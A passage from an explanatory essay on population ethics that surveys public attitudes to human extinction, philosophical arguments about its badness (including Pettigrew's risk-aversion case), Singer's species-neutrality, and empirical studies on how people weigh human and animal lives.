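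The researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to become the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. About 71 per cent of the Americans and 64 per cent of the Chinese gave a threshold above their own estimate of the risk. Yet 63 per cent of the same Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority, so at least a third of them must have contradicted themselves. It is easy to agree that a goal should be the highest priority when the question doesn't mention the other goals that would rank below it.

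The other American survey named the alternatives and asked participants to rank eight issues. Extinction came sixth, with an average rank of 5.32, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Participants disagreed a lot about extinction. Its ranks had a standard deviation of 2.73, compared with the 2.29 that an even spread over all eight places would give. Many people must therefore have put it near the top or near the bottom.

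A threshold of 30 per cent seems very high for an event that would kill everyone. Even a 5 per cent risk means 400 million expected deaths among people alive today, which is alarming without counting future generations. But whether reducing a risk is the best use of money also depends on how far the money would reduce it. An extra billion dollars for healthcare might do more good than the same amount spent on a danger that nobody knows how to reduce. In the first American survey, 92 per cent of participants said that some actions would reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, though the researchers acknowledge that people may still doubt that we can find actions that make a real difference.

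In the first experiment, the researchers asked 1,000 Americans how likely the death of the entire human population would have to be for reducing that risk to become the top priority. To try to lower this threshold, they first asked some participants the same question about a city of one million people, so that they would notice how much larger the stakes of extinction are. These participants gave a median threshold of 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. All participants then rated whether limited resources should go to reducing extinction risks or to each of five other issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risks). The two groups' averages, 0.64 and 0.54, did not differ significantly.

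In the second experiment, about half of the 568 participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it is. In one exercise, a volcanic eruption was unlikely but still worth preparing for because it could kill thousands. Although 85 per cent of the trained participants solved at least two of three practice problems, the training did not change their thresholds or priorities. It did lower their estimates of the probability of extinction, to a median of 5 per cent compared with 12 per cent in the control group. As a result, 77 per cent of the trained participants had a threshold above their own estimate, compared with 61 per cent of the control group.

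Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, but they also consider that participants may have been unable to apply the training to extinction, or may already have reasoned in roughly this way. Their data count somewhat against fixed priorities. On the same scale, the control group averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, a difference of 1.2 points, which is far larger than the effect of either intervention. Participants in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would kill everyone in the world, while those in the second had just estimated the probability of extinction. The context of the question may therefore matter more than people's stated views about probability.

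Neither experiment shows that people give future generations less weight. The training taught people to multiply but didn't address whose welfare to multiply, which an impartial person also has to decide. The researchers say they did not rigorously examine moral preferences for people who already exist. Such a preference could explain why healthcare ranks so high, but so could the belief that governments know how to improve hospitals.

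### Losses that a sum of welfare leaves out

Two of the reasons that Americans endorsed most strongly, lost progress and a duty to future generations, are not obviously about the amount of welfare in the world. Philosophers have also given many such reasons. Parfit thought his conclusion should appeal both to utilitarians and to people who care most about science, art and moral progress. Someone in the second group might think extinction would be uniquely bad because we have barely begun to understand the universe or build a just society, and nobody could finish the work.

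Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. Contractualists think that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that only the last two reasons count for them, because people who never exist have no complaint to make and a civilisation isn't a person. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "equivalence views", on which extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, from "further-loss views", on which it also involves an additional loss.

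The prospect of human extinction might be more traumatic than it first appears. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines a woman who will live to a normal age but knows that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after her death. If she is researching a cure for cancer that will take decades to develop, her work has lost much of its point. Scheffler thinks that many activities with a less obvious connection to the future would also come to seem pointless.

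Samuel Scheffler considers a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. He expects that people would despair. Nobody dies early, so their despair can't be fear for themselves or for those they love. He concludes that it matters a great deal to us that people we will never meet live after us, and that in some ways this matters more than our own survival, because we all know that we will die and still find plenty worth doing.

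Scheffler's argument gives us a strong reason to want successors, but a weaker one to want a billion years of them. He discusses a scene in the film *Annie Hall* in which a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because an end that distant shouldn't make homework pointless. The reason Scheffler identifies also belongs to whichever generation is alive. Handfield, in *A good exit*, similarly argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks the impartial reasons are likely to eventually switch to favouring its end.

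Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, offers a reason to preserve humanity that doesn't depend on anyone's projects. He contrasts two explanations of why we should ensure its survival. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he develops, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. As Fanciullo (2024) describes, Frick compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Someone who properly values such a thing will be disposed to keep it in existence.

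Frick's view lets us accept the intuition of neutrality and still agree with Parfit. Humanity would survive an 80 per cent catastrophe but not extinction, so the second step involves a loss that the first doesn't. The size of this loss need not depend on whether 10¹⁶ or 10³² people would have lived, because a culture isn't a thousand times as valuable if a thousand times as many people belong to it. But Frick's comparison with art doesn't establish how much the loss of humanity itself should count, or whether it outweighs 6.4 billion deaths.

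It is also unclear what has to survive for humanity to survive. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, observes that people rarely use the word to mean only the humans alive now, and that Frick leaves open what would count as humanity's survival. The answer affects whether AI systems could ever count as humanity's successors.

### Whether risk-averse people should welcome extinction

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that the future would be good, which adding up welfare doesn't guarantee. Da Silva argues that on most plausible consequentialist views extinction isn't necessarily bad, since large enough gains for the present generation could make up for the lost welfare. With 10¹⁶ good lives at stake, those gains would have to be worth about 1.25 million good lives for each person alive today. No such gains are needed if the future would contain more misery than happiness, as people who count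 the suffering of animals may expect.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), Pettigrew argues that even someone who expects the future to be good on balance may have reason to prefer extinction. The argument depends on how to treat risk. Suppose Sheila, a birdwatcher, gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but it seems rational for her to choose the first.

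The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits this choice. Ordinary expected utility multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. In Buchak's theory, the weight of an outcome is instead

R(probability of getting at least that much) − R(probability of getting more),

where R is a function that represents someone's attitude to risk. If R(x) = x, the weights are the ordinary probabilities. If R(x) = x¹·⁵, bad outcomes get more weight and good outcomes get less. For a birdwatcher with this attitude, an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none is worth about the same as seeing 35 for certain, which Pettigrew considers only moderately risk-averse.

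He applies the theory to four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure, so ten billion people living like that for a billion years are worth 10¹⁹ units. He assigns the worst future a value of −10¹⁹. The probabilities are his own assumptions, and the last column shows how they change when R(x) = x¹·⁵.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
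|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

Suppose a donor could reduce the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, making each of the other futures slightly more likely. This would raise expected utility by about a billion units, because the long happy future is a hundred times as probable as the long miserable one. But for a risk-averse donor, the miserable future has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so making both more likely is worse overall. Such a donor should prefer a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity.

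Pettigrew finds that his conclusion still holds when he changes the probability of extinction or how much a donation affects it. But it depends on the long happy future being extremely unlikely. Suppose the probability of that future is 10 per cent and that of the long miserable future is 0.1 per cent. The ratio is still a hundred to one, but the risk-averse weights are now about 3.2 per cent and 0.15 per cent, so the same donor should want humanity to survive. People who are reasonably hopeful about the future can therefore accept Pettigrew's theory of risk and reject his conclusion.

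Counting goods other than happiness can also reverse the result. If art and knowledge made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, without making the long miserable one any worse, the donor in the example would favour survival. A slightly more cautious donor, with an exponent of 1.6, would not favour survival even if art and knowledge made the happy future eight times as good. Pettigrew doubts that humanity's mere existence adds value in the way Frick's view might suggest. He thinks we value humans for their potential to create, love and make each other happy, which they never fulfil in the long miserable future.

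Pettigrew suggests that the argument applies even to people who like taking risks. He imagines a climber leading seven others on a rope. She must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch and cannot consult them, but she knows that five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because anyone who chooses for others and might seriously harm them should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since many of the people affected by humanity's future will probably be cautious, a donor who likes taking risks may also have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

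Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest that a duty not to expose people to serious risks of harm without their consent more naturally explains the intuition that the leader should turn back. They claim only that this duty fits common intuitions better than Pettigrew's principle does, not that it really exists. It also explains why doctors may perform a risky operation that is likely to help if the patient agrees, even when they don't know how cautious the patient is in general. Pettigrew's principle seems to tell them not to operate.

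They also doubt that we can defer to the attitudes to risk of people whose existence depends on our choice. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and will grow up cautious. Or she can wait and have a different child, who is certain to have a satisfactory life but will grow up to love risks. If she has the first child, deferring to that child's caution implies that she should have waited. If she waits, deferring to the second child's love of risk implies that she should have had the first. Mogensen raises a related problem in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, arguing that no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk gives acceptable results when the number of people can vary.

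Even for a very cautious donor, extinction may not be the best way to avoid a miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that it would be better to shift probability from miserable futures to good or middling ones, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism. Pettigrew's own calculations partly support them. The donor in the example favours survival if donations also bring a fairly small improvement in the quality of the future, though more cautious donors need a much larger one.

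The argument also faces a practical objection. Most people want children, so humanity is unlikely to end by general agreement, and any serious attempt to end it would probably have to be violent. Such an attempt could leave survivors in a much worse world, making a long, miserable future more likely. Pettigrew doesn't ask anyone to redirect their donations. He says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw, and many of his readers will take the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises.

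## Singer's case for species-neutrality and its use by effective altruists

Pettigrew's four futures include only human lives, as do most estimates of the loss from extinction. Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasures of any sentient being, and Peter Singer developed that thought into a sustained argument about how people treat animals. He published it in 1974 as an essay, *All Animals Are Equal*, which became the first chapter of *Animal Liberation* in 1975. He rewrote the book in 2023.

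### Equal consideration of interests

The argument has four premises:

1. A being has a moral claim on us only if it has interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for it.
2. A being has interests if, and only if, it can suffer or enjoy its life.
3. Like interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
4. An individual's species is no better a reason for giving its interests less weight than its race or sex would be.

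It follows that a pig's pain matters as much as an equal pain in a human. In *Animal Liberation Now*, Singer explains that a child who kicks a stone along the road does it no harm, because nothing we do to a stone affects its welfare. A mouse, however, has an interest in not being kicked, because it will suffer. Singer calls people speciesists if they favour human interests on the basis of species alone, or if they care more about dogs than about pigs with similar interests.

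Singer's argument rests mostly on the principle that like interests deserve equal weight, which he calls equal consideration of interests. He reaches it by asking what people mean when they say that all humans are equal. Humans differ in intelligence, strength and even how much pain they can feel, so human equality must be a rule about how to weigh people's interests. If that rule ignores differences in ability between humans, it is hard to see why the same differences should count against animals.

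In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend Sidgwick's claim that reason can show us that a stranger's good matters as much as our own. They argue that evolution explains why people put themselves and their relatives first, which gives us some reason to distrust the habit. Evolution doesn't so easily explain why anyone would accept Sidgwick's principle. However, evolution also produced our powers of reasoning, and people who reason carefully still disagree about the principle.

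The philosopher Shelly Kagan doubts that Singer's principle has any better support than its rivals. Hopster (2019) explains in *The Speciesism Debate* that Kagan suggests it might matter whose pain it is, so that a human's pain counts for more. Kagan has only an intuition to support this, but he thinks Singer also has only an intuition for drawing the line at sentience. Hopster replies that a racist could claim in the same way that pain matters more when it belongs to a white man. That is a good reason to want more than an intuition, although it doesn't prove that species is like race.

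Singer may also be wrong that only beings who can suffer or enjoy life have moral claims. Mogensen discussed this in a December 2025 interview that Qureshi and Wiblin published for 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to effective altruists. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious and have intellectual and moral aims but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Mogensen shares Chalmers's view that it would be wrong to kill millions of them to give a hamster a treat. If so, Singer's criterion leaves out some beings with moral claims, but including them wouldn't exclude animals such as pigs.

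Applying the argument requires knowing which animals can suffer. Singer thinks the evidence for mammals and birds is overwhelming. In one experiment, chickens from commercial flocks were offered two feeds of different colours, one containing an anti-inflammatory drug. Lame birds chose more of the drugged feed, and the more they ate, the less they limped. In other experiments, researchers injected vinegar or bee venom into the lips of fish. The fish breathed faster, rubbed their lips and ignored things they would normally react to, and they recovered sooner when given morphine. Singer thinks fish deserve the same consideration as birds, but warns that scientists have studied pain in only a few of the roughly 33,000 fish species.

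### The argument from lesser capacities

A common objection to species-neutrality is that humans are rational, plan ahead and know right from wrong. Singer answers, as Bentham did, that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Some humans with brain damage or a genetic condition will never match the mental abilities of some animals. Any ability demanding enough to exclude every pig will therefore exclude some humans too, and anything all these humans have, such as the capacity to feel pain, pigs have as well. Someone who bases moral status on mental abilities must either accept treating these humans as we treat pigs or object to treating pigs that way.

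A baby will normally grow into a rational adult, which might set it apart from a dog, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a person who will never be able to speak. The philosopher Stanley Benn proposed treating individuals according to what is normal for their species. In the 1974 essay, Singer replied that if average intelligence differed between races, the same reasoning would let us judge people by the average for their race. Benn's defenders can say that a severe mental disability is a misfortune for a human, whereas being unable to read is not a misfortune for a dog. That is true, and a reason to give the human extra help, but it doesn't explain why the same pain should matter less in the dog.

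The argument works only against people who base human priority on mental abilities. Experiments that Singer cites suggest that few people really do, and some philosophers, such as Bernard Williams, have thought that being human is reason enough to give humans priority. A person could also accept the argument and conclude that some humans matter less than we thought, rather than that animals matter more. Singer wants to raise the status of animals, but his views about killing have led critics to accuse him of lowering the status of these humans.

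### What equal consideration does not require

In 1792 the philosopher Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for women's rights by arguing that it would give rights to "brutes" as well. Singer accepts that dogs have no right to vote, because they can't understand what voting means, but young children have no right to vote either. Equal consideration can lead to different treatment, because individuals need different things. Children need to learn to read, while pigs may need only the company of other pigs, enough food and room to roam.

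The same act can also hurt one animal more than another. In *Animal Liberation*, Singer observes that a slap that makes a baby cry would hardly bother a horse. Objecting more strongly to slapping the baby therefore need not reflect a bias towards humans. But a hard enough blow would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby, and the principle implies that this blow is just as bad.

Equal consideration doesn't make every life equally valuable either. In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), Singer told the economist Tyler Cowen that a rich and fulfilling human life arguably contains more happiness than a cow's or a sheep's. In a 2014 lecture for the Carnegie Council, he similarly limited Sidgwick's principle of impartiality to individuals capable of broadly similar amounts of welfare. Someone who is neutral between species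 can therefore save a person rather than a pig from a fire if the person has more to lose.

Hopster raises the more serious difficulty that human and animal interests may often be too different for anyone to say when they are alike. It is hard to know how much grazing would be as good for a cow as finishing a novel is for its author. Singer thinks that rough comparisons are enough to condemn factory farming, because the suffering is so much greater than the benefit. But he told Cowen that he couldn't say whether the world would be better if humans had never settled the Americas and left them to the bison. Comparing the future of humanity with the future of animals seems at least as hard.

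### Killing and replacing

The Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". If nobody ate bacon, most pigs would never live. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a contented pig with five good years ahead of it, and raises another that will have five equally good years. On the total view, this doesn't make the world worse. On the prior-existence view, which counts only those who will exist whatever we do, the second pig's happiness can't make up for the first pig's death.

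In *Taking Life*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) calls this the replaceability argument. He says it wouldn't justify eating most meat, because animals in factory farms seem to have lives that are a burden to them. It also has awkward implications for humans. If happy lives are good whoever has them, perhaps a much larger number of happy mice should replace us. And if pigs are replaceable, so are humans with similar minds. Singer imagines parents who order a clone of their child, engineered never to develop beyond the mental level of an infant. The clone lives happily until the child needs an organ, and the payment for the organ funds the next clone, who would otherwise never have existed.

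Singer supports replaceability with a case from Parfit. One pregnant woman refuses a harmless pill that would prevent her child from having a disability. Another woman conceives a child who will have the same disability, although she could have waited three months and had a different child without it. Both seem to act equally wrongly, but only the first has harmed her child. Benefits to people we create therefore seem to matter as much as benefits to people who already exist.

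McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, objects that both women will have one child whatever they do, whereas replacing a pig means creating an animal rather than creating none. He compares saving a 20-year-old who will live to 80 with creating a person who will live to 60. Each adds sixty years of life, but it is hard to believe we have equally strong reasons to do both.

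For most of his career, Singer thought that persons, meaning beings aware of themselves as existing over time, were not replaceable. As a preference utilitarian, he judged actions by how far they satisfied preferences. A person usually wants to go on living, and creating somebody else doesn't satisfy that want. An animal with no idea of its own future has no such preference. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009) recounts that he once suggested applying the total view to these animals and the prior-existence view to persons, but dropped this in his second edition.

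The philosopher Lori Gruen doubts that the line between persons and other animals is so clear. She argues that a cow walking towards greener grass wants something in the future, and that killing the cow on the way frustrates that desire. In his reply, published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer agreed that animals can anticipate the future to different degrees, and that our judgements about killing should reflect this.

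The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart questioned whether Singer's view protected even persons from being replaced. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, he asked, why can't the preferences of newly created people? Singer answered that creating a preference is like taking on a debt, and satisfying the preference only pays off the debt. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. However, everyone has some unsatisfied preferences, so on this view every life ends in debt, and it would have been better if none of us had been born. To avoid that conclusion, Singer added a second kind of value, which good lives have regardless of anyone's preferences.

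McMahan argues that this brings replaceability back. Suppose a new person's life will contain 10 units of frustrated preferences and 50 units of the second kind of value, so creating that person does 40 units of good on balance. If killing somebody frustrates preferences worth 100 units, then creating three such people more than makes up for it. Singer could say that no amount of the second kind of value can outweigh a frustrated preference, but then having children would be wrong. McMahan would instead accept a moral constraint against killing that becomes stronger as an individual's psychological capacities increase, which utilitarians can't accept.

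Singer's teacher R. M. Hare treated impartiality as part of the meaning of moral language. Singer said in an interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's website, Preposterous Universe, that this wasn't enough for him, and that he later came to agree with Sidgwick that some moral judgements are rational. He also became a hedonistic utilitarian, who judges actions by the pleasure and pain they cause.

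In *Practical Ethics*, Singer had criticised hedonistic utilitarianism for making persons replaceable. McMahan finds the discussion of this problem in *The Point of View of the Universe* brief and inconclusive. He also argues that Singer's later switch to hedonism makes no difference, because replaceability depends on whether a theory counts the welfare of those we create, not on whether welfare consists in pleasure or satisfied preferences. The fear and grief that killing causes give a hedonist reason not to kill people only when others will find out. On the total view, even humanity is replaceable, and Singer told Cowen that he would side with wise aliens who had to replace us to make a better world.

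### Impartiality among effective altruists

Effective altruists use impartiality as a working rule. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and trying to do it. He tentatively takes the good to be welfare, with everyone's welfare counting equally. This means that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same individuals and differ only in who has which level of welfare.

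This is the swapping rule for generations, extended to all individuals. If it covers animals, a world with a person at welfare level 10 and a pig at level 2 is exactly as good as one with the same person at 2 and the same pig at 10. The rule doesn't cover comparisons between worlds with different individuals, so people who disagree about creating happy lives can all accept it. MacAskill also doesn't claim that anyone has a duty to do the most good.

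Many effective altruists work on chickens because they take the rule seriously. It takes well over a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one cow, so a person who replaces beef with chicken may cause far more animals to suffer. Saulius Šimčikas (2019) of Rethink Priorities estimated that campaigns to get companies to raise their animal welfare standards affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent. Suppose a good malaria charity can save a child for about $5,000, and the child then lives another 60 years. On the lowest estimate, the same money spent on a campaign would affect 45,000 years of chicken life, or 750 for each year of the child's life. The campaign would therefore do more good if it improved each chicken year by more than a 750th of the value of a year of the child's life.

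### How much a chicken can feel

Bob Fischer and his colleagues at Rethink Priorities tried to make such comparisons less arbitrary. Their *Welfare Range Estimates* (2023) compares species by welfare range, the difference between the best and the worst an animal can feel at a given time. If human feelings run from −100 to +100 and a chicken's from −33 to +33, the chicken's welfare range is about a third of a human's.

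The team assumed that welfare consists of pleasure and pain. They searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for evidence of more than 90 traits that might bear on an animal's capacity for feeling, such as anxiety-like behaviour and various kinds of learning. They estimated how likely each species was to have each trait, and used several models to convert the traits into a welfare range, with the human range set at 1. Finally, they combined the models' results and adjusted them for the probability that each species is sentient. The table gives a sample of their figures.

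| Animal | Median estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The figure for chickens means that the worst pain a chicken can feel is about a third as bad as the worst pain a human can feel for the same length of time, assuming that both ranges have the same shape. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. A chicken's life is also much shorter, and the chicken may experience only a small part of its range. The estimate is very uncertain, since the upper figure is more than 400 times the lower one.

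Critics doubt that a list of traits can measure the intensity of feelings. An animal that can learn in ten ways may not feel pain any more strongly than one that can learn in five. Some would rather compare neuron counts. A chicken has roughly 200 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, which would give the chicken a weight of about 0.002. Fischer's team argued that there is little reason to think the intensity of experience increases in proportion to the number of neurons. Both objections seem right, so neither method gives us much confidence in a precise number.

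Averaging over the uncertainty also gives different answers depending on the unit used. Suppose a chicken's range is equally likely to be the same as a human's or a hundredth of it. In human units, a chicken is worth either 1 or 0.01, which averages 0.505. In chicken units, a human is worth either 1 or 100, which averages 50.5 and makes a chicken worth only about 0.02 of a human. The two answers differ by a factor of about 25, although the beliefs behind them are the same. Philosophers call this a two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle about choosing between two envelopes of money.

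### When the sum includes farmed animals

Singer has also applied impartiality to the survival of humanity. In *Preventing Human Extinction* (2013), he, Nick Beckstead and Matt Wage consider the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago, which some scientists think nearly wiped out our ancestors. They argue that if it had killed them all, those deaths would have been trivial compared with the loss of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived since. They reach much the same conclusion as Parfit, that the worst thing about extinction today would be that future generations would never exist.

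Singer told Cowen that human extinction would be just as great a loss even if the universe contained many other intelligent species. This reflects the separability of the total view, on which those we don't affect make no difference. But humans do affect animals, which the Toba example leaves out.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 8 billion humans have lives worth +1 each, and that 80 billion farmed animals have lives as bad, relative to their welfare range, as human lives are good relative to the human range. If an animal's welfare range is w times a human's, each animal's life is worth −w, and total welfare in billions is 8 − 80w.

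| Weight of an animal (w) | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | about 7.8 billion |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.332 | about −18.6 billion |

Total welfare is negative when the weight w is above 0.1. This weight stands for how much an animal can feel, so a person can use a low w without being a speciesist. The number of animals matters just as much. According to Singer, people raise and kill about 83 billion mammals and birds a year, but most chickens live for only a few weeks, so far fewer are alive at once. With 25 billion animals, total welfare is negative only when w is above 0.32. Adding farmed fish would lower that threshold again.

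Cowen asked Singer about the "meat-eater problem", the concern that saving lives and reducing poverty may increase animal suffering because people tend to eat more meat as they get richer. Singer had long expected rich societies to eventually treat animals much better, but said he had become less confident after 48 years of relatively little progress. If nothing improved in another 70 or 80 years, he thought there would be a real question whether it would have been better if people had never become prosperous enough to farm animals this way.

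### Whether animal suffering makes extinction desirable

A negative total today wouldn't show that humanity should end. Mogensen points out in the interview that current trends would have to continue or get worse for that to follow, and it isn't obvious that they will. Most of the world came to reject slavery relatively suddenly, and something similar could happen with animals. If the median weight for chickens, 0.332, applies to all 80 billion animals and everything else stays the same, the future as a whole is still good on balance as long as factory farming lasts for less than about 30 per cent of it.

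Humans have also greatly reduced the number of wild animals, but that is a loss of welfare only if the animals' lives are worth living. Mogensen sees good reason to doubt this, because hunger, disease and predators cause so much suffering. If most wild lives are bad, destroying habitats reduces suffering, so someone who holds factory farming against humanity because animals suffer should count the loss of wildlife in its favour.

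Perhaps many wild animals have lives that are only just worth living. On the total view, enough of these lives could be better than a flourishing human civilisation, which is a version of the repugnant conclusion. Mogensen suggests that people who reject that conclusion might prefer fewer humans whose lives contain knowledge, autonomy and meaning. But this reply applies only to lives that are barely worth living, and doesn't help to offset the misery of farmed animals.

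*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) sets out an argument that no amount of human flourishing could offset the worst suffering. Its first premise is that some population in agony is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly worse than nothing. Its second is that adding happy lives always makes the world worse if enough of these slightly bad lives are added with them. Together, the premises imply that adding the population in agony makes the world worse, however many happy lives are added with it. The total view avoids this conclusion by rejecting the first premise, since it implies that enough slightly bad lives are worse than any given amount of agony. If factory farms contain suffering this severe, anyone who accepts Mogensen's premises faces a strong argument against a future that includes such farms.

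Even then, ending humanity might not end the suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that sentient life could evolve again and suffer for hundreds of millions of years, whereas a surviving humanity might abolish suffering for good, though it is far from certain that it would want to. The way humanity ends also matters. Mogensen notes that an asteroid, or an AI system that turned everything into paperclips, would kill wild animals as well as people. Their deaths would make extinction worse if their lives are good, but better if their lives are mostly miserable.

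These possibilities also give longtermists a reason to care about animals directly. If animals continue to outnumber humans, most of the welfare at stake in the future could be theirs, depending on how much they can feel. People may farm far more fish and insects, or take animals to other planets and create new ecosystems full of suffering. A common reply is that moral progress and meat grown without animals will solve the problem in time. Mogensen warns that factory farming has been hard to give up because people are used to cheap meat, and that preventing a bad practice is easier than ending it once it is established. This is a reason to act before new kinds of farming become widespread.

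Mogensen still thinks extinction would be very bad, though he believes these arguments should make us somewhat less certain of it. On the illustrative sum, closing the factory farms would be a better remedy than extinction. If we leave wild animals aside, extinction would raise the total from −18.6 billion to zero, while closing the farms would raise it to 8 billion if the same 8 billion people went on living equally good lives.

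## How people weigh humans, animals and digital minds

Someone who saves a person rather than a pig may believe that people can think and plan in ways pigs can't, that people suffer more, or that being human matters in itself. Only the last reason is speciesist. We can't tell from the choice alone which reason someone had, because a typical human differs from a typical pig in all three respects.

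Psychologists can test why people favour humans over animals by asking about humans who lack the usual mental capacities. If people protect humans for their mental capacities, they should protect a chimpanzee at least as much as a less capable human. If they care about the capacity to suffer, they should put a puppy before a patient who will never feel anything again. If they favour the human in both cases, neither capacity can fully explain the preference, and species is a likely explanation.

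### Sacrificing a few to save more

The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed, without fully endorsing, the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, side-constraints forbid killing one person to save five, but killing one chicken to save five chickens is permitted. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) reports ten studies, with 4,662 participants, that tested whether ordinary people think this way.

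In the first study, a rare virus is about to kill 100 individuals. The only way to find a vaccine is to infect ten healthy individuals of the same species, who will die. Each of 905 Americans read about one species and rated the sacrifice from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). The species is the same on both sides, so someone who thinks pigs matter very little has no reason to find this trade better for pigs than for humans, since the hundred pigs it saves matter as little as the ten it kills.

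| Species | Average rating | Never right, however many it saves | Number it must save (median of the others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% | 100 |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% | 50 |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% | 50 |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 | 30% | 45 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% | 50 |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% | 50 |

Participants were far more willing to sacrifice animals than humans. The researchers conclude from all their studies that people protect humans most, followed by dogs, chimpanzees, pigs and finally objects. The order among animals is less certain than the gap between animals and humans. In this study, dogs and chimpanzees got the same average rating, and the only significant differences among the animals were between pigs and pandas and between pigs and dogs.

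Nozick's slogan doesn't fit these answers well, because a quarter of participants said it would never be right to kill the ten pigs. Indifference to pigs doesn't seem to explain ratings near the middle of the scale. If it did, ratings for objects should be even closer to the middle, but in another study, 603 Americans gave an average rating of 4.70 to sacrificing dogs and pigs and 5.83 to destroying ten paintings or chairs to save a hundred. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, conclude that most people apply side-constraints to animals too, but much weaker ones.

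People might also accept these sacrifices because numbers matter more to them when the victims are animals. To check this, the researchers used a method called process dissociation, which adds dilemmas where the harm does more damage than it prevents. In a pair of cases that Jaquet, Gouiran and Cova (2022) used in *Utilitarianism and the Moral Status of Animals*, a driver can avoid a mother and child only by hitting an old woman or, in the added version, a group of schoolchildren. Let W be the proportion of harms a participant rejects when they make things worse overall, and B the proportion they reject when they make things better. Then

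concern for numbers = W − B

aversion to harm = B / (1 − (W − B)).

Suppose someone rejects 90 per cent of the harmful trades and 60 per cent of the beneficial ones when the victims are human, but only 50 and 20 per cent when they are animals. Their concern for numbers is 0.3 in both cases, while their aversion to harm falls from 0.86 to 0.29. Among the 124 actual participants, aversion to harm was also much weaker for animals, and concern for numbers didn't differ significantly, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest difference.

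People show a stronger preference for humans when asked to trade off one species against another. In another of the studies, participants answered four short questions about killing ten individuals to save a hundred.

| Act | Morally right | Never right, however many it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 10 humans to save 100 pigs | 4.2% | 83.8% |
| Kill 10 humans to save 100 humans | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| Kill 10 pigs to save 100 pigs | 80.3% | 18.3% |
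| Kill 10 pigs to save 100 humans | 83.8% | 14.8% |

At least 37 per cent of participants must have thought that saving enough humans could justify killing ten humans, but that saving any number of pigs could not. A general ban on killing can't explain this. A low but positive weight on pigs can't explain it either, if these participants meant their answers literally, because enough pigs would then outweigh ten humans.

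The preference for humans also appeared when people could give away real money. The researchers led 208 Oxford students to believe, falsely, that the university planned painful medical experiments on 50 infants, or on 50 young pigs, to help thousands of the same species. The students could give part of their £3 payment to a group opposing the project. They gave an average of 52 pence when the subjects were infants and 21 pence when they were pigs.

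### Whether mental capacities explain the difference

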